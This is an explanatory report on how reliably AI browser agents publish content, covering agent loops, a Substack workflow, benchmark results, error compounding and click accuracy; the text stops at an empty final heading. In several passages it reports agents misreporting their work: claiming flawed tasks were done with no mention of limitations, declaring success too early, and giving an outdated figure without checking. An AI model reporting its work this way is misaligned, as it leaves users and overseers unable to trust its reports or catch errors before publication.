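# How reliably AI agents publish content through a web browser

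## What does an AI agent do when it publishes a page through a browser?

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser by looking at pages and issuing clicks, keystrokes and navigation commands. People use browser agents to fill in forms, collect data, test websites and publish content. When publishing, the agent puts text and images into a blog, a newsletter, a shared document or a content management system (CMS), which is software such as WordPress for writing, storing and publishing web pages. The agent uses the same buttons and text boxes as a person would, often while logged in to the user's account.

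Software can also publish without a browser. Many sites offer an API, an interface through which a program sends content directly instead of clicking through pages. An agent needs the browser when a site has no API. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples of tools that its agent can reach only through a browser.

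Products of this kind changed quickly during 2026. Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, now comes with every paid Claude plan, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* also describes a browser inside the Claude desktop app. OpenAI had built a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, around its agent, but scheduled it to close on 9 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. Some of its agent features were to move to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). OpenAI also offers a browser that runs on remote computers, as part of ChatGPT Work. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, had mixed results with it in August, mainly because of trouble at login screens.

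### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot operate a browser by itself. A separate program, the harness, shows the model the page, carries out its actions and limits its steps. *The Current State of Browser Agents* (Wu and Marshall, 2025) describes the cycle that most such systems share. The agent observes the page, reasons about the next useful action and acts, then observes the changed page and repeats the process.

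Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, 27 by default, for actions such as loading an address, clicking, typing, scrolling and reading the page. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs. The harness performs the action in the browser and returns the result, and the model replies again.

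The model may also send several actions at once, for example to click a field, type some text and press Enter. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first one that fails. Sending actions together saves time, but the model does not see the page between them. A click on the wrong field does not count as a failure, because the browser did perform the click, so the harness goes on to type the text into that field.

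The loop ends when the model replies with ordinary text instead of requesting another action, or when the harness reaches its round limit. The loop itself doesn't check the published page, so it can end without the page having been published correctly. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, and advises developers to instruct it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after each step.

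### Two ways of seeing a page and two ways of pointing at it

The simplest way to show a model a page is to send it a screenshot. The model replies with the coordinates to click, measured in pixels from the left and top edges. AI Village, a project that gives each of a group of AI agents its own computer, uses this method for most of them. Its server clicks at those coordinates, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The method works on anything that appears on a screen, but the model has to estimate the position from an image.

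The alternative is text. Browsers keep a description of each page's elements and their roles, the accessibility tree, so that screen readers can present the page to blind users. A harness can give the model that description and add a label to each element. A blog editor might come out like this, in a simplified and invented example:

```
textbox "Title" [ref_4]
textbox "Post body" [ref_5]
button "Add image" [ref_6]
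button "Continue" [ref_7]
```

Element references are labels for the elements on a page. To press a button, the model sends the button's label, such as "ref_7", and the harness looks up the element with that label. If a banner loads at the top and pushes everything down by 80 pixels, coordinates from an old screenshot no longer match the button's position, but the reference still identifies the same button.

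Anthropic treats references as expired once the tab loads another page or the current page changes substantially. After that, the harness should return an error, and the model reads the page again. Playwright's guide *Snapshots* has the same rule for a similar page-reading tool, made by the team behind the widely used Playwright browser automation library.

Each method misses some information. The accessibility tree often has no useful entry for a drawing canvas, an embedded video or a frame from another site. It is also a poor guide to how a page looks, so the model needs a screenshot for layout and images. Most current systems can supply both, and Anthropic advises reading the tree first and taking a screenshot when appearance matters.

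A screenshot shows only the part of the page inside the browser window, and Anthropic's page-reading tool also leaves out elements outside the window unless the model requests them. An agent that pastes in a long article and looks at the page once therefore sees only one of many screenfuls.

### One post, step by step

*AI-Powered Cross-Posting*, by a blogger with the Substack address myronkoch, describes a complete publishing workflow. Substack hosts blogs and emails their posts to subscribers. The blogger writes in markdown, a plain-text format that uses symbols to mark headings and links. Substack can't import markdown, so he has Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, copy each post across by controlling Chrome through the Claude extension. The account is detailed, but it is one person's description of his own system.

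A single command checks the post and sends it to the blogger's own website for publication before the agent opens the Substack editor. The table below shows the later steps. The blogger lists some of the failures in the middle column, and the others follow from how each step works.

| Step | What can go wrong | Can the author undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the markdown file to HTML, the code of web pages | The script mishandles a table or a code block | Yes; the result is only a file on his computer |
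| Open Substack and click "New post" | The login has expired, or the click lands on something else | Yes; he can delete a stray draft |
| Type the title and paste the body | The editor alters or drops formatting | Yes, while the post is a draft |
| Add the cover image | The upload stalls, or the wrong file goes in | Yes, while the post is a draft |
| Set the subtitle, audience and email delivery | The email box stays ticked | Yes, until he publishes |
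| Click "Continue" and "Publish now" | A flawed post goes out | The web page, yes; the email, no |
| Record the address and report success | The report is wrong | Yes, once somebody notices |

Most of the work is in pasting the text. Substack's text box is a rich-text editor, which handles headings, links and images and converts whatever is pasted into its own internal copy of the document. Raw markdown comes out mangled, but HTML works, at least when the clipboard holds it as rich text, as the programmer Willison found with the same editor. The agent then takes a screenshot to check the formatting. The blogger lists automatic formatting verification among the features he still wants, so the workflow as described doesn't check the parts of a post outside that screenshot.

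Clicking the button to upload the image opens a file picker that belongs to the operating system, and a browser tool cannot click inside it. The blogger therefore used AppleScript, the Mac's scripting language, to type the file's location into the picker, with half-second pauses between keystrokes. Such a script types into whichever window is in front, so if the picker opened late, the file path could end up somewhere else, conceivably in the article. Newer tools have made this workaround unnecessary. Anthropic now lets Claude Code attach files to upload fields directly, up to 10 MB at a time.

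Until the agent reaches the publish screen, mistakes do little harm because the post is a draft that nobody else can see. Substack's guide to its editor (2018) explains that a post goes to both the web and email by default, that the author can email it only once, and that later edits change only the web copy. The author can correct or delete the page, but not the emails that subscribers have already received.

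Other email services have the same limit. In *unsend button*, a thread on the forum of the email service Constant Contact, PikeC asked for a way to recall messages that nobody had opened yet. The company replied that only internal mail systems can do this, and that the remedy is to send a corrected email. On Substack, sending a correction means creating a new post.

So the outcome of the most consequential step depends on one tick box, "Send to subscribers". The blogger's detailed instructions have the agent untick it for posts he wants to publish without sending an email. His shorter diagram of the same workflow omits this step and goes from setting the audience to "Continue" and "Publish". An agent that followed the diagram exactly would keep Substack's default and send the email.

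In *I Post Daily, But Email Weekly*, Gaulard describes a newer version of the screen in which the final button reads "Send to everyone now" while the email box is ticked and "Publish now" once it is unticked. An agent, or a person who confirms the step beforehand, can tell from the label whether the click will send an email.

The blogger estimates that the automated process takes about 1 minute, against 6 to 11 minutes by hand, but he gives no record of timed runs. Nearly all of the saving comes from pasting and formatting, which he puts at 30 seconds instead of 5 to 10 minutes. In a companion post, *The Pipeline Vision*, he lists the same manual work on Substack as 3 minutes for copying, 10 for reformatting, 5 for images and 1 for publishing, or 19 minutes in all. That post's total of "47+ minutes" of busywork for the whole process also includes 10 minutes for writing the article and 5 for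 previewing the post and fixing problems, but the 1-minute estimate for the automated process includes no time for a person to read the result.

His other figure, that automation handles 90% of the work, is also an estimate. It describes how much of the work he no longer does himself, so it doesn't show how often posts come out right.

### Capability and reliability

The workflow shows that an agent is capable of publishing a formatted post with an image on Substack, meaning that it can do so at least once. Reliability is a stronger property, which requires the agent to do the job every time and do nothing else along the way.

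The gap between the success rate for single actions and the success rate for whole tasks grows with the length of the task. The blogger's detailed version has about twenty actions. If each one succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent never recovered from an error, all twenty would succeed in about 82% of runs (0.99²⁰). With sixty actions, that would fall to about 55%. Wu and Marshall note that some tasks that change a website take nearly three times as many steps as tasks that only read one, and they give this as one reason why agents in their 2025 tests did worse at writing than at reading.

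Real agents recover from some errors. In the blogger's workflow, the agent reads the page again and retries after a failed click. The calculation therefore underestimates reliability when the agent notices its mistakes, but it is more accurate for mistakes the agent misses, such as a paragraph that disappeared below the visible part of the page.

Past success is also a weaker guide to future success than with most software, because the website can change between runs. The blogger keeps a file of exact steps and element names for Substack and has to update it when Substack changes its pages.

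The requirement to do nothing else is easy to overlook, because an agent can complete its task and still cause trouble. When Wu and Marshall tested agents on restaurant websites, they received notifications of real bookings and had to cancel them. Similarly, an agent might publish a correct page but also email it to every subscriber when the author wanted it only on the web. A test that checked only whether the page existed would count that run as a success.

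## How often do browser agents finish this kind of work correctly?

The best results in tests from 2026 range from under 3% to 98%, depending on the work and how strictly the testers graded it. The highest comes from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), where agents edited Excel, Word and PowerPoint files in a browser. The lowest comes from *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), which used KNOWS, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from the University of Utah. Agents had to research a subject on the live web and turn the findings into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck.

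A third benchmark, *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) from Carnegie Mellon University, falls between the other two. It gives agents long tasks across several live websites, and the best agent tested in April completed 44.5% of them. By October, *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had reached 88% on the same tasks with a newer model and a different harness.

| Test | Work | Best average score | Tasks fully right |
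|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 52 edits to Office files | 98% | at least 96% |
| Gill and colleagues | 110 documents, spreadsheets and slide decks based on web research | 65% | 2.7% |
| Jang and colleagues, April | 200 long tasks on live websites | 69% | 44.5% |
| Lu, Lee and colleagues, October | the same 200 tasks | – | 88% |

The average score gives partial credit for partly correct tasks, so it is a fair guide to how much a person would have to fix before publication. If nobody checks the result first, the last column matters more.

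### Editing a document when the content is given

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave each agent a short brief and the files to work on. In its illustrative example, a spreadsheet of office supplies is missing the total for June. The agent clicks the empty cell, types 200 and saves. A program then opens the saved file and checks that the cell shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. The grading uses fixed rules and no AI model.

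The agents worked from screenshots alone. Office for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, so a harness cannot read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's code. Most tasks allowed 120 rounds of the agent loop and up to two hours.

Three models scored 98% under these conditions: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5. Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Models lost points mostly by misreading the screen, which accounted for between 48% and 100% of the lost points in each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited.

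Opus lost points on only two tasks, both of which required it to follow a drawn line. It completed the other 50 without a fault, which gives the 96% in the table. Its 98% average implies that it earned only about half of the points on those two. A leading model can therefore do one kind of task badly despite a high average, and an author whose articles contain diagrams for the agent to interpret may see more errors than the score suggests.

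The agents seldom disclosed their errors. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations, so its report was a poor way to find errors. Flawed attempts were uncommon for the leading models.

Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models a tool for running code on the files and another for viewing images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way and cost less:

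| Model | Cost per attempt in the browser | Cost per attempt with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

Code saved more on a separate set of banking tasks, which allowed 350 to 900 rounds each. It cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and about 90% for GPT-6 Luna. An author who can give the agent a file or connect it to a site's API therefore has little reason to make it click through pages.

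### Finding the content and arranging it

The KNOWS tasks let the agent decide much of what the result should contain, whereas the office tasks specified this in the brief and files. In one KNOWS task, a teacher wants a presentation on the history of video games for a class of 12-year-olds. The title slide needs large, bold, dark-orange text, the teacher's name and a background image with a credit. The agent must then divide the subject into five sections and find a reliable source for each. Each section needs its own slide with a bold italic heading, bullet points from the source, a citation in the lower left corner, and an image on the right with a credit beneath it. The presentation ends with a summary slide.

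This is close to preparing an illustrated blog post, apart from the slide format. The instructions average about 200 words. The people who made the reference answers took a median of 2.3 hours per task, according to their edit logs.

Gill and colleagues wrote a grading program for every task, with about 25 checks each. Some checks use fixed rules to test, for example, whether a heading is bold. Others use an AI model to judge, for example, whether a picture fits the subject. A task counts as fully right only if the agent's work passes every check.

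The best agent was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, running Claude Opus 4.7. It got 3 of the 110 tasks fully right, all of them text documents. No other agent completed any. The table gives the average share of checks that each agent passed. The researchers ran BrowserGym, an open-source harness, with the accessibility tree alone and, for two of the models, also with screenshots.

| Harness | Model | Checks passed |
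|---|---|---|
| Comet | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.7% |
| BrowserGym with screenshots | GPT-5.5 | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | chosen automatically | 40.6% |
| BrowserGym with screenshots | Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% |
| BrowserGym, text only | GPT-5.5 | 38.0% |
| BrowserGym, text only | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.4% |
| BrowserGym, text only | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 appears three times, with scores from 13.6% to 64.7%. Adding screenshots nearly tripled its score, and switching to Comet's harness added another 26 percentage points.

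Comet did best on checks for exact matches, such as a required word, number or formatting setting, passing 83% of them. It passed 69% of the checks judged by an AI model, which include whether a passage is faithful to its source. It passed 65% of the checks on position, such as whether an image sits on the right or text overlaps a picture, but only 56% of those in slide decks. It passed about two thirds of the checks on whether it had found the right information. The errors were often serious enough to spoil the finished work. One slide deck passed 59% of its checks, but the researchers considered it practically unusable because of its layout.

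Part of the gap between these results and the 98% for office edits exists because the office edits were tested with newer models. Gill and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whereas Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 series. The newer models would probably do better on KNOWS, so 2.7% is not a good estimate of what agents can do in December 2026.

The choice of office software makes little difference to how well the agent does. Gill and colleagues had Comet repeat five tasks in Microsoft's web apps instead of Google's. Comet did better in Microsoft's apps on two tasks, worse on two and the same on one.

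The nature of the work probably matters more. Another Artificial Analysis benchmark, AA-Briefcase, doesn't test browser use but has models carry out long office projects using thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model at the benchmark's launch, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the 91 tasks. Models can therefore have a very low rate of complete success even without any clicking, when they have to find the relevant material and decide what to do with it.

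### Longer tasks

To build the Odysseys tasks, Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people to label parts of their own browsing histories, then combined related parts into longer tasks. They also wrote some tasks themselves and generated others with an AI model, which people then reviewed. An easy task might involve finding a recipe, checking whether a shop stocks a pot in light green and finding a repair video. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a game, transport, a place to stay and local food at each stop.

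Each task has about six requirements. An AI model uses the agent's screenshots and actions to judge each requirement separately. This method gave the same verdict as human graders on whether the whole task was done correctly in 93% of 120 runs.

At the launch in April, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. Many of the failures came from running out of steps rather than from an accumulation of small slips. The harness limited each run to 100 steps, and Opus reached that limit on 39% of tasks. In 6 of the 12 runs where it met no requirements, it kept gathering information until the steps ran out and left the document empty. GPT-5.4 tended to fail by stopping early. In 4 of its 7 runs with a score of zero, it wrote a long, sensible plan and then stopped after a few steps.

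Opus completed many more tasks with 200 steps than with 100. An author who gives an agent a long assignment should know the step limit, because an agent can do good research and still run out of steps before it delivers anything to publish.

Later systems improved the results largely by changing how the model carries out tasks. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, gave GPT-5.4 a command line instead of a mouse. The model writes and runs short programs that control the browser, reads their output, and takes a screenshot only when it needs one. A single program can fill in an entire form or repeat a search on twenty pages, so the model makes fewer decisions. It also keeps its notes in files, so they remain available however long the task becomes.

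This raised GPT-5.4's share of completed Odysseys tasks from 33.5% to 60.1%. The developers found that the model often reported success too early, so they required the agent to run a final program in a fresh folder and pass its own review of the logs and screenshots before it could finish. CUAWright, a later system of the same kind, reached 77.5% with GPT-5.4 and 88.0% with GPT-5.5.

The benefit was much greater for long tasks than for short ones. Lu, Lee and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's score from 83.4% to 88.1% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 shorter tasks on live websites, and from 3.7% to 69.7% on the hard Odysseys tasks.

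In June 2026, *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* described a consistent pattern across benchmarks, citing Odysseys among others, in which success fell sharply as tasks got longer. By October the pattern was much weaker. With GPT-5.5, CUAWright completed 93.3% of the easy tasks, 89.1% of the medium ones and 85.3% of the hard ones.

Better models also account for some of the progress. UI-Venus-2, a 27-billion-parameter model for operating user interfaces, completed 66.3% of the Odysseys tasks and met 80.4% of their requirements on average, according to the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026).

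The harness also matters for desktop programs. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) compares two agents that both ran Claude Opus 5 with a limit of 100 steps on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Anthropic's agent scored 83.4%, and the agent with the new harness scored 93.5%. An author who reads that a model scored 90% therefore cannot assume that a browser extension running the same model will do as well.

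The Webwright developers note that clicks and keystrokes still work in places that programs controlling the browser cannot easily reach, and they expect agents to use both methods. The Odysseys tasks mostly involve searching, reading and comparing, so the 88% is weak evidence of how well such programs would handle a blog editor.

### How errors add up

Success rates multiply across a post's requirements, just as they do across an agent's actions. Suppose a post has 25 requirements, such as the right headings, working links and correct image credits. If the agent meets each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 25 right in about 60% of posts (0.98²⁵). At 99.5% per requirement, the figure rises to 88%. To get 95% of posts fully right, the agent would have to meet each requirement about 99.8% of the time.

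Actual results are far from what the assumption of independence predicts, as the next table shows. The table includes OSWorld 2.0, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes as a benchmark of 108 long desktop and web tasks with an average of about 27 checkpoints each. The fourth column is a rough calculation that applies the average score to every requirement.

| Test and agent | Requirements per task | Average share met | Tasks fully right if errors were independent | Tasks fully right in the test |
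|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 68.9% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 68.3% | under 0.01% | 31.4% |
| KNOWS, Comet | 25 | 64.7% | under 0.01% | 2.7% |

In all three tests, agents completed far more tasks than the calculation predicts, because errors cluster in some tasks and leave others entirely correct. Errors cluster because tasks differ in difficulty and because one mistake can cause several others. If a slide is missing, for example, so are its heading, text and image. On KNOWS, 78 of Comet's failed checks failed only because something they depended on had already failed.

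If most of an agent's errors are clustered in a few posts, a person can find those posts with a quick look. Finding the errors takes much longer when they are spread thinly, such as one wrong link in every second post.

Agents recover from some errors but repeat others. Artificial Analysis found that, for four of the models it tested, between 29% and 54% of the lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt. If failures were independent, an agent that fails one time in ten would fail three times in a row only once in a thousand. But a third attempt doesn't help if the agent misreads the same figure every time, and three matching results may give the author false confidence.

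A better harness can raise the share of tasks completed correctly by proportionally more than it raises the average score. On 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 55.8% to 66.9%, a relative gain of about 20%, while the share of tasks completed fully correctly rose from 20.6% to 35.3%, a relative gain of about 70%.

On KNOWS, Comet met almost as many requirements on average as Claude Opus 5 did on OSWorld 2.0, but it completed far fewer tasks because its errors were spread over nearly all of them. This may be partly because each task combines research, writing and layout, so an agent that is weak at any of these will lose points.

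Grading errors may also lower the scores. An expert who reviewed 100 of the grading programs' verdicts agreed with 82 of them. If a program wrongly rejected 5% of correct items, each independently, a flawless document with 25 items would pass every check only 28% of the time. The real rate is unknown, and the researchers did make sure that their own reference answers passed.

Some checks also require a record of the websites the agent visited, which Comet does not supply, so 114 of its 939 failed checks could not be scored, 104 of them in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet with any such check could not count as fully right. However, in 667 of the failures, the program examined the work and rejected it. That is about six per task, so better grading would probably raise the 2.7%, but not to a high figure.

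### Publishing itself

No large public test covers the whole process of publishing a post, from draft to live page. Artificial Analysis's office tasks end with a saved file. Jang and colleagues designed their tasks around searching and comparing, and avoided actions with real consequences, such as submitting forms. Gill and colleagues left out posting on blogs and sending emails or messages because mistakes there could affect other people.

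The existing results are still a rough guide to parts of the job. When the author supplies the finished text and exact instructions, the work resembles the office edits, which leading models do almost perfectly. If the agent must also research the subject, write the text and choose the images, the work is more like the KNOWS tasks, for which only older models have results. There is no comparable figure for the steps that make a post public, which in the Substack workflow include choosing the audience, unticking the email box and pressing the final button.

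The older evidence on such steps is discouraging, even apart from the gap between reading and writing that Wu and Marshall found. *Web Bench*, a test by Skyvern, which sells browser automation, reported much lower pass rates for a group of tasks that included downloading files and getting through two-factor login. Some agents could not find the right button, for example to close a pop-up window. Others clicked "Submit" and treated the job as finished when the site had responded with a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors.

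Those pass rates are too old to apply to current models, and the office study suggests that leading agents now rarely click in the wrong place. But its tasks were in Microsoft's editors, where saving a file does not normally bring up a captcha. A blog or forum may well show one when the agent tries to post, and the draft then stays unpublished until somebody solves it.

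## Why does an agent click or type in the wrong place?

A misplaced action is a click, keystroke or post that lands on the wrong element, page, account or item. Some come from poor aim, such as a click 20 pixels to the left of a small icon. In others, the agent clicks the button it chose but has the wrong post open or is logged in to the wrong account. Newer models aim much better than older ones, but better aim doesn't help an agent that is on the wrong page.

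### From an intention to a click

To press a button, an agent has to describe the target, find it on the page, turn its location into a coordinate or an element reference, perform the action and check the effect. It can go wrong at any of these steps.

Suppose an agent needs to save an unfinished post, and the editor has "Save draft" and "Publish" buttons side by side. A description such as "the button at the top right that saves the post" fits both. A better description gives the element's role and exact label, such as "the 'Save draft' button". In a list of posts where every row has an "Edit" link, the description also needs the post's title.

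An agent that works from screenshots has to find its target in the image. According to *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026), which describes a web navigation system, the box a model draws around its target rarely lines up with a single clickable element. The box may contain several candidates or miss the target by a few pixels. SuperBrowser therefore compares the element at the centre of the box with the label the model predicted. If they don't match, it samples a grid of 25 points across the box and picks the best candidate based partly on its label.

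The accessibility tree makes this step easier, but an agent can still choose the wrong element. If a site's developers didn't name the title and body fields, the tree just lists two text boxes.

Next, the harness has to interpret the model's coordinates, and systems measure these differently. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a web agent that counts pixels from the top left corner of the visible part of the page. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) uses a grid from 0 to 999, whatever the size of the screen. The middle of a screen 1,920 pixels wide is at about 960 in pixels and about 500 on the grid, so a harness that uses the wrong system will miss it by hundreds of pixels. A similar error occurs if the harness shrinks the screenshot before sending it to the model and doesn't scale the answer back up. These errors affect nearly every click, so a developer should notice them quickly.

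Errors with element references are more sporadic. Suppose an editor redraws its toolbar after an automatic save, and the harness renumbers the elements. Number 7 might be "Save draft" before the redraw and "Publish" after it, so an agent using the old number would click the wrong button. If the harness rejects old references, as Anthropic advises, the agent gets an error message instead.

A click can also fail because of how the agent's software performs it. Amazon AGI Lab's *What makes browser use hard for AI Agents?* explains that a click is a series of events: the pointer moves over the button, the mouse button goes down and comes up, and the browser registers a click. A website can respond to any of these events and may require them in a certain order. The lab's first system called the browser's built-in click function, which often worked but failed on sites that needed the whole series.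 Its second system imitated every event, but it needed a lot of maintenance and still sometimes failed. The lab then switched to Playwright.

Keystrokes go to whichever field is active. If an agent clicks on the body of a post and the editor doesn't respond, the cursor may still be in the title field, and the agent then types the whole article there without getting an error message. Pop-ups can also misdirect clicks, because a browser passes a click to whatever is on top at that point. If a newsletter offer opens over the "Save draft" button just after the agent takes a screenshot, the agent clicks the offer instead.

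Finally, the agent has to check what its action did. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to open the profile of "Mark Johnson". The page loaded slowly and a banner popped up briefly. The agent assumed the profile had opened, but the browser was still showing the profile of "mike_chen", and the agent's next actions applied to that profile.

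The same mistake could put a company's announcement on an employee's personal account if the agent clicks to switch accounts and starts writing before a slow page has made the switch. Every later click would still hit its target, so a test of click accuracy would not reveal the error.

### Coordinates or element references?

Neither way of pointing works everywhere. The table compares them in situations that a publishing agent is likely to meet.

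| Situation | Clicking at coordinates | Clicking by element reference |
|---|---|---|
| The editor draws its text on a canvas | Works if the model can see the target | Usually impossible, because the tree has no entry for the drawn text |
| An icon has no text label | Works if the model recognises the picture | The tree may list only a button without a name |
| The element is further down the page | The agent has to scroll first | Works if the harness lists elements outside the window |
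| The element is hidden | The model cannot see it | The model may choose it if the harness lists it, but the click fails |
| The page shifts after the agent has looked | The click lands on whatever has moved there | The harness still finds the element |
| The site replaces the element with a new copy | Works if the copy is in the same place | The reference expires |
| A pop-up covers the button | The click lands on the pop-up | A careful harness reports an error instead of clicking |

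References are safer for ordinary buttons and fields, mainly because a failed reference tends to produce an error message, whereas a misplaced coordinate still produces a click somewhere. The agent needs coordinates for canvases and unlabelled icons. The NorthCUA agent has both references and coordinates.

### How accurately do models find a target on the screen?

Researchers call the ability to find the right place on a screen grounding. The usual test gives a model a screenshot and an instruction, and counts a click as correct if it lands inside the target's box. ScreenSpot-Pro, a widely used test set, has high-resolution screenshots from 23 professional applications with unusually small and crowded targets, according to *UI-Zoomer* (2026). In a comparison of published results, *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with *GUI-Lens* (2026), a method that crops the screenshot in stages to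 zoom in on the target.

*PointerBench* (2026), from October, tests fine targets in three settings. These are some of its success rates:

| Model | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 36.2% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
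| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 23.0% |

Models have improved quickly, and the leading ones in this table have since had successors. The models in the table are still weakest on text. This matters for publishing because an agent must place the cursor exactly to add a link or correct a word in an article. It can often avoid the problem by using the keyboard or the editor's search function.

Some models also have trouble finding icons. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL found 35.8% of the icons in office software from a single view of the screen, and 67.9% when it could inspect likely regions more closely. An editor's toolbar consists largely of such icons, so an agent that can zoom in has an advantage in using it.

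These scores seem to conflict with the office tests by Artificial Analysis, in which five models lost no points for errors in clicking, typing or saving. The difference is partly because the office tests used newer models. An agent at work can also notice a missed click and correct it, whereas a grounding test normally grades only where the agent clicks. A score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that 17% of an agent's clicks go wrong in ordinary use.

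In other ways, grounding tests understate the problem. They supply a page that has already loaded, so they cannot show whether an agent would open the wrong post or click before the page loads. They also count all misses equally, even though clicking "Publish" by mistake may do more harm than clicking empty space.

Most of these tests also show each target in only one position. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved the same icons around ten screenshots, in 48,000 placements, and found that each of five open models had blind zones where it missed far more often. Qwen3-VL-32B was weak in a band near the middle of the screen. Across all the parts of the screen where its accuracy fell below 80%, it hit the target only 19% of the time.

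To check that position was the cause, the researchers shifted ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots so that targets moved into or out of a model's blind zone. Accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on average when targets moved into the zone and rose by 8.1 when they moved out. Shifts that did not cross the zone's boundary changed accuracy by less than one point. The researchers could produce similar blind zones by leaving parts of the screen out of a model's training examples.

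A model may find a button reliably until somebody resizes the window. An author can reduce this risk by always running the agent in a window of the same size. The five models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones, and it is unknown whether the commercial ones also have blind zones.

### When the website changes

The Substack blogger keeps a file of exact steps and has to update it when the site changes. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this problem in agents that learn reusable procedures, called skills, on one version of a site and then attempt the same tasks on a changed version. Its 355 tasks cover GitLab for software projects, Magento for online shops, and WordPress, where the tasks involve posts, pages, menus, media and comments.

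The researchers ran their own copies of the sites so they could change one thing at a time. For GitLab and Magento, the changed site was a much later release. For WordPress, it was the same content with a different theme, the set of templates that controls how a site looks. They tested both versions of each site as they were, with altered styling and page code, and with a pop-up that covered the page until the agent closed it, for a total of six conditions.

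The table gives the average success rates of four methods for learning skills, each tested with three models.

| | No further change | Altered styling and code | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 46.4% | 41.1% | 22.0% |
| New version or theme | 35.5% | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The pop-up reduced success by far the most, although the agent had to close it only once per task. Averaged over all six conditions, the methods' success rates ranged from 32% to 63% on WordPress and from 14% to 28% on the other two systems. The WordPress figures don't show the effect of the new theme alone. A theme mainly changes the pages that visitors see and leaves most of the editing screens unchanged, so a redesign of the editor could well reduce success more.

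Outdated skills caused only part of the decline. Much of it must come from the agents' difficulty with the changed pages, because two of the methods called a saved skill less than once in five tasks.

Chen and colleagues also examined Magento tasks that an agent running GPT-5 mini had solved before a change and failed after it. With the new version, the agent sometimes finished early with a wrong answer. When asked for the total of the last five completed orders, it reported an outdated figure after one step, without opening the relocated order page. With altered page code, it kept trying to choose an option from a filter that had become a table header. With the pop-up, it ran out of steps in 26 of 29 cases. In one of these, it noticed something was wrong and asked whether it could proceed, but never closed the pop-up.

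An agent that gets stuck usually leaves the post as a draft, so it is less dangerous to an author than one that clicks the wrong thing. The study tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all released in 2025 and well behind today's best models. Current models would probably score much higher, so the study is more useful for showing which changes hurt performance than for predicting how often agents fail.

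The researchers' proposed fix changes how the agent picks its next action but leaves the saved skills as they are. The model generates two possible actions. The harness checks whether each action's target exists on the current page, is visible and enabled, and has nothing covering it. It then scores both actions, and the model uses this information to choose one.

With GPT-5 mini, this raised average success from 37.9% to 41.3%. The gain was largest on the original sites with a pop-up, from 26.7% to 33.2%. Further tests on Magento suggest that the comparison did most of the work:

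| How the agent chose its action | Success on Magento |
|---|---|
| Took the model's first suggestion | 32.7% |
| Took the action with the best score from the page checks | 27.9% |
| Had the model compare two suggestions without page checks | 37.0% |
| Had the model compare two suggestions with page checks | 39.2% |

Relearning the skills on the new version of Magento did not help. When a pop-up appeared, agents succeeded in 14.9% of tasks with the relearned skills, 16.7% with the old skills, and 18.4% with the old skills and the repair. Updating an agent's instruction file therefore doesn't protect it against something the file doesn't mention.

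### When the connection fails

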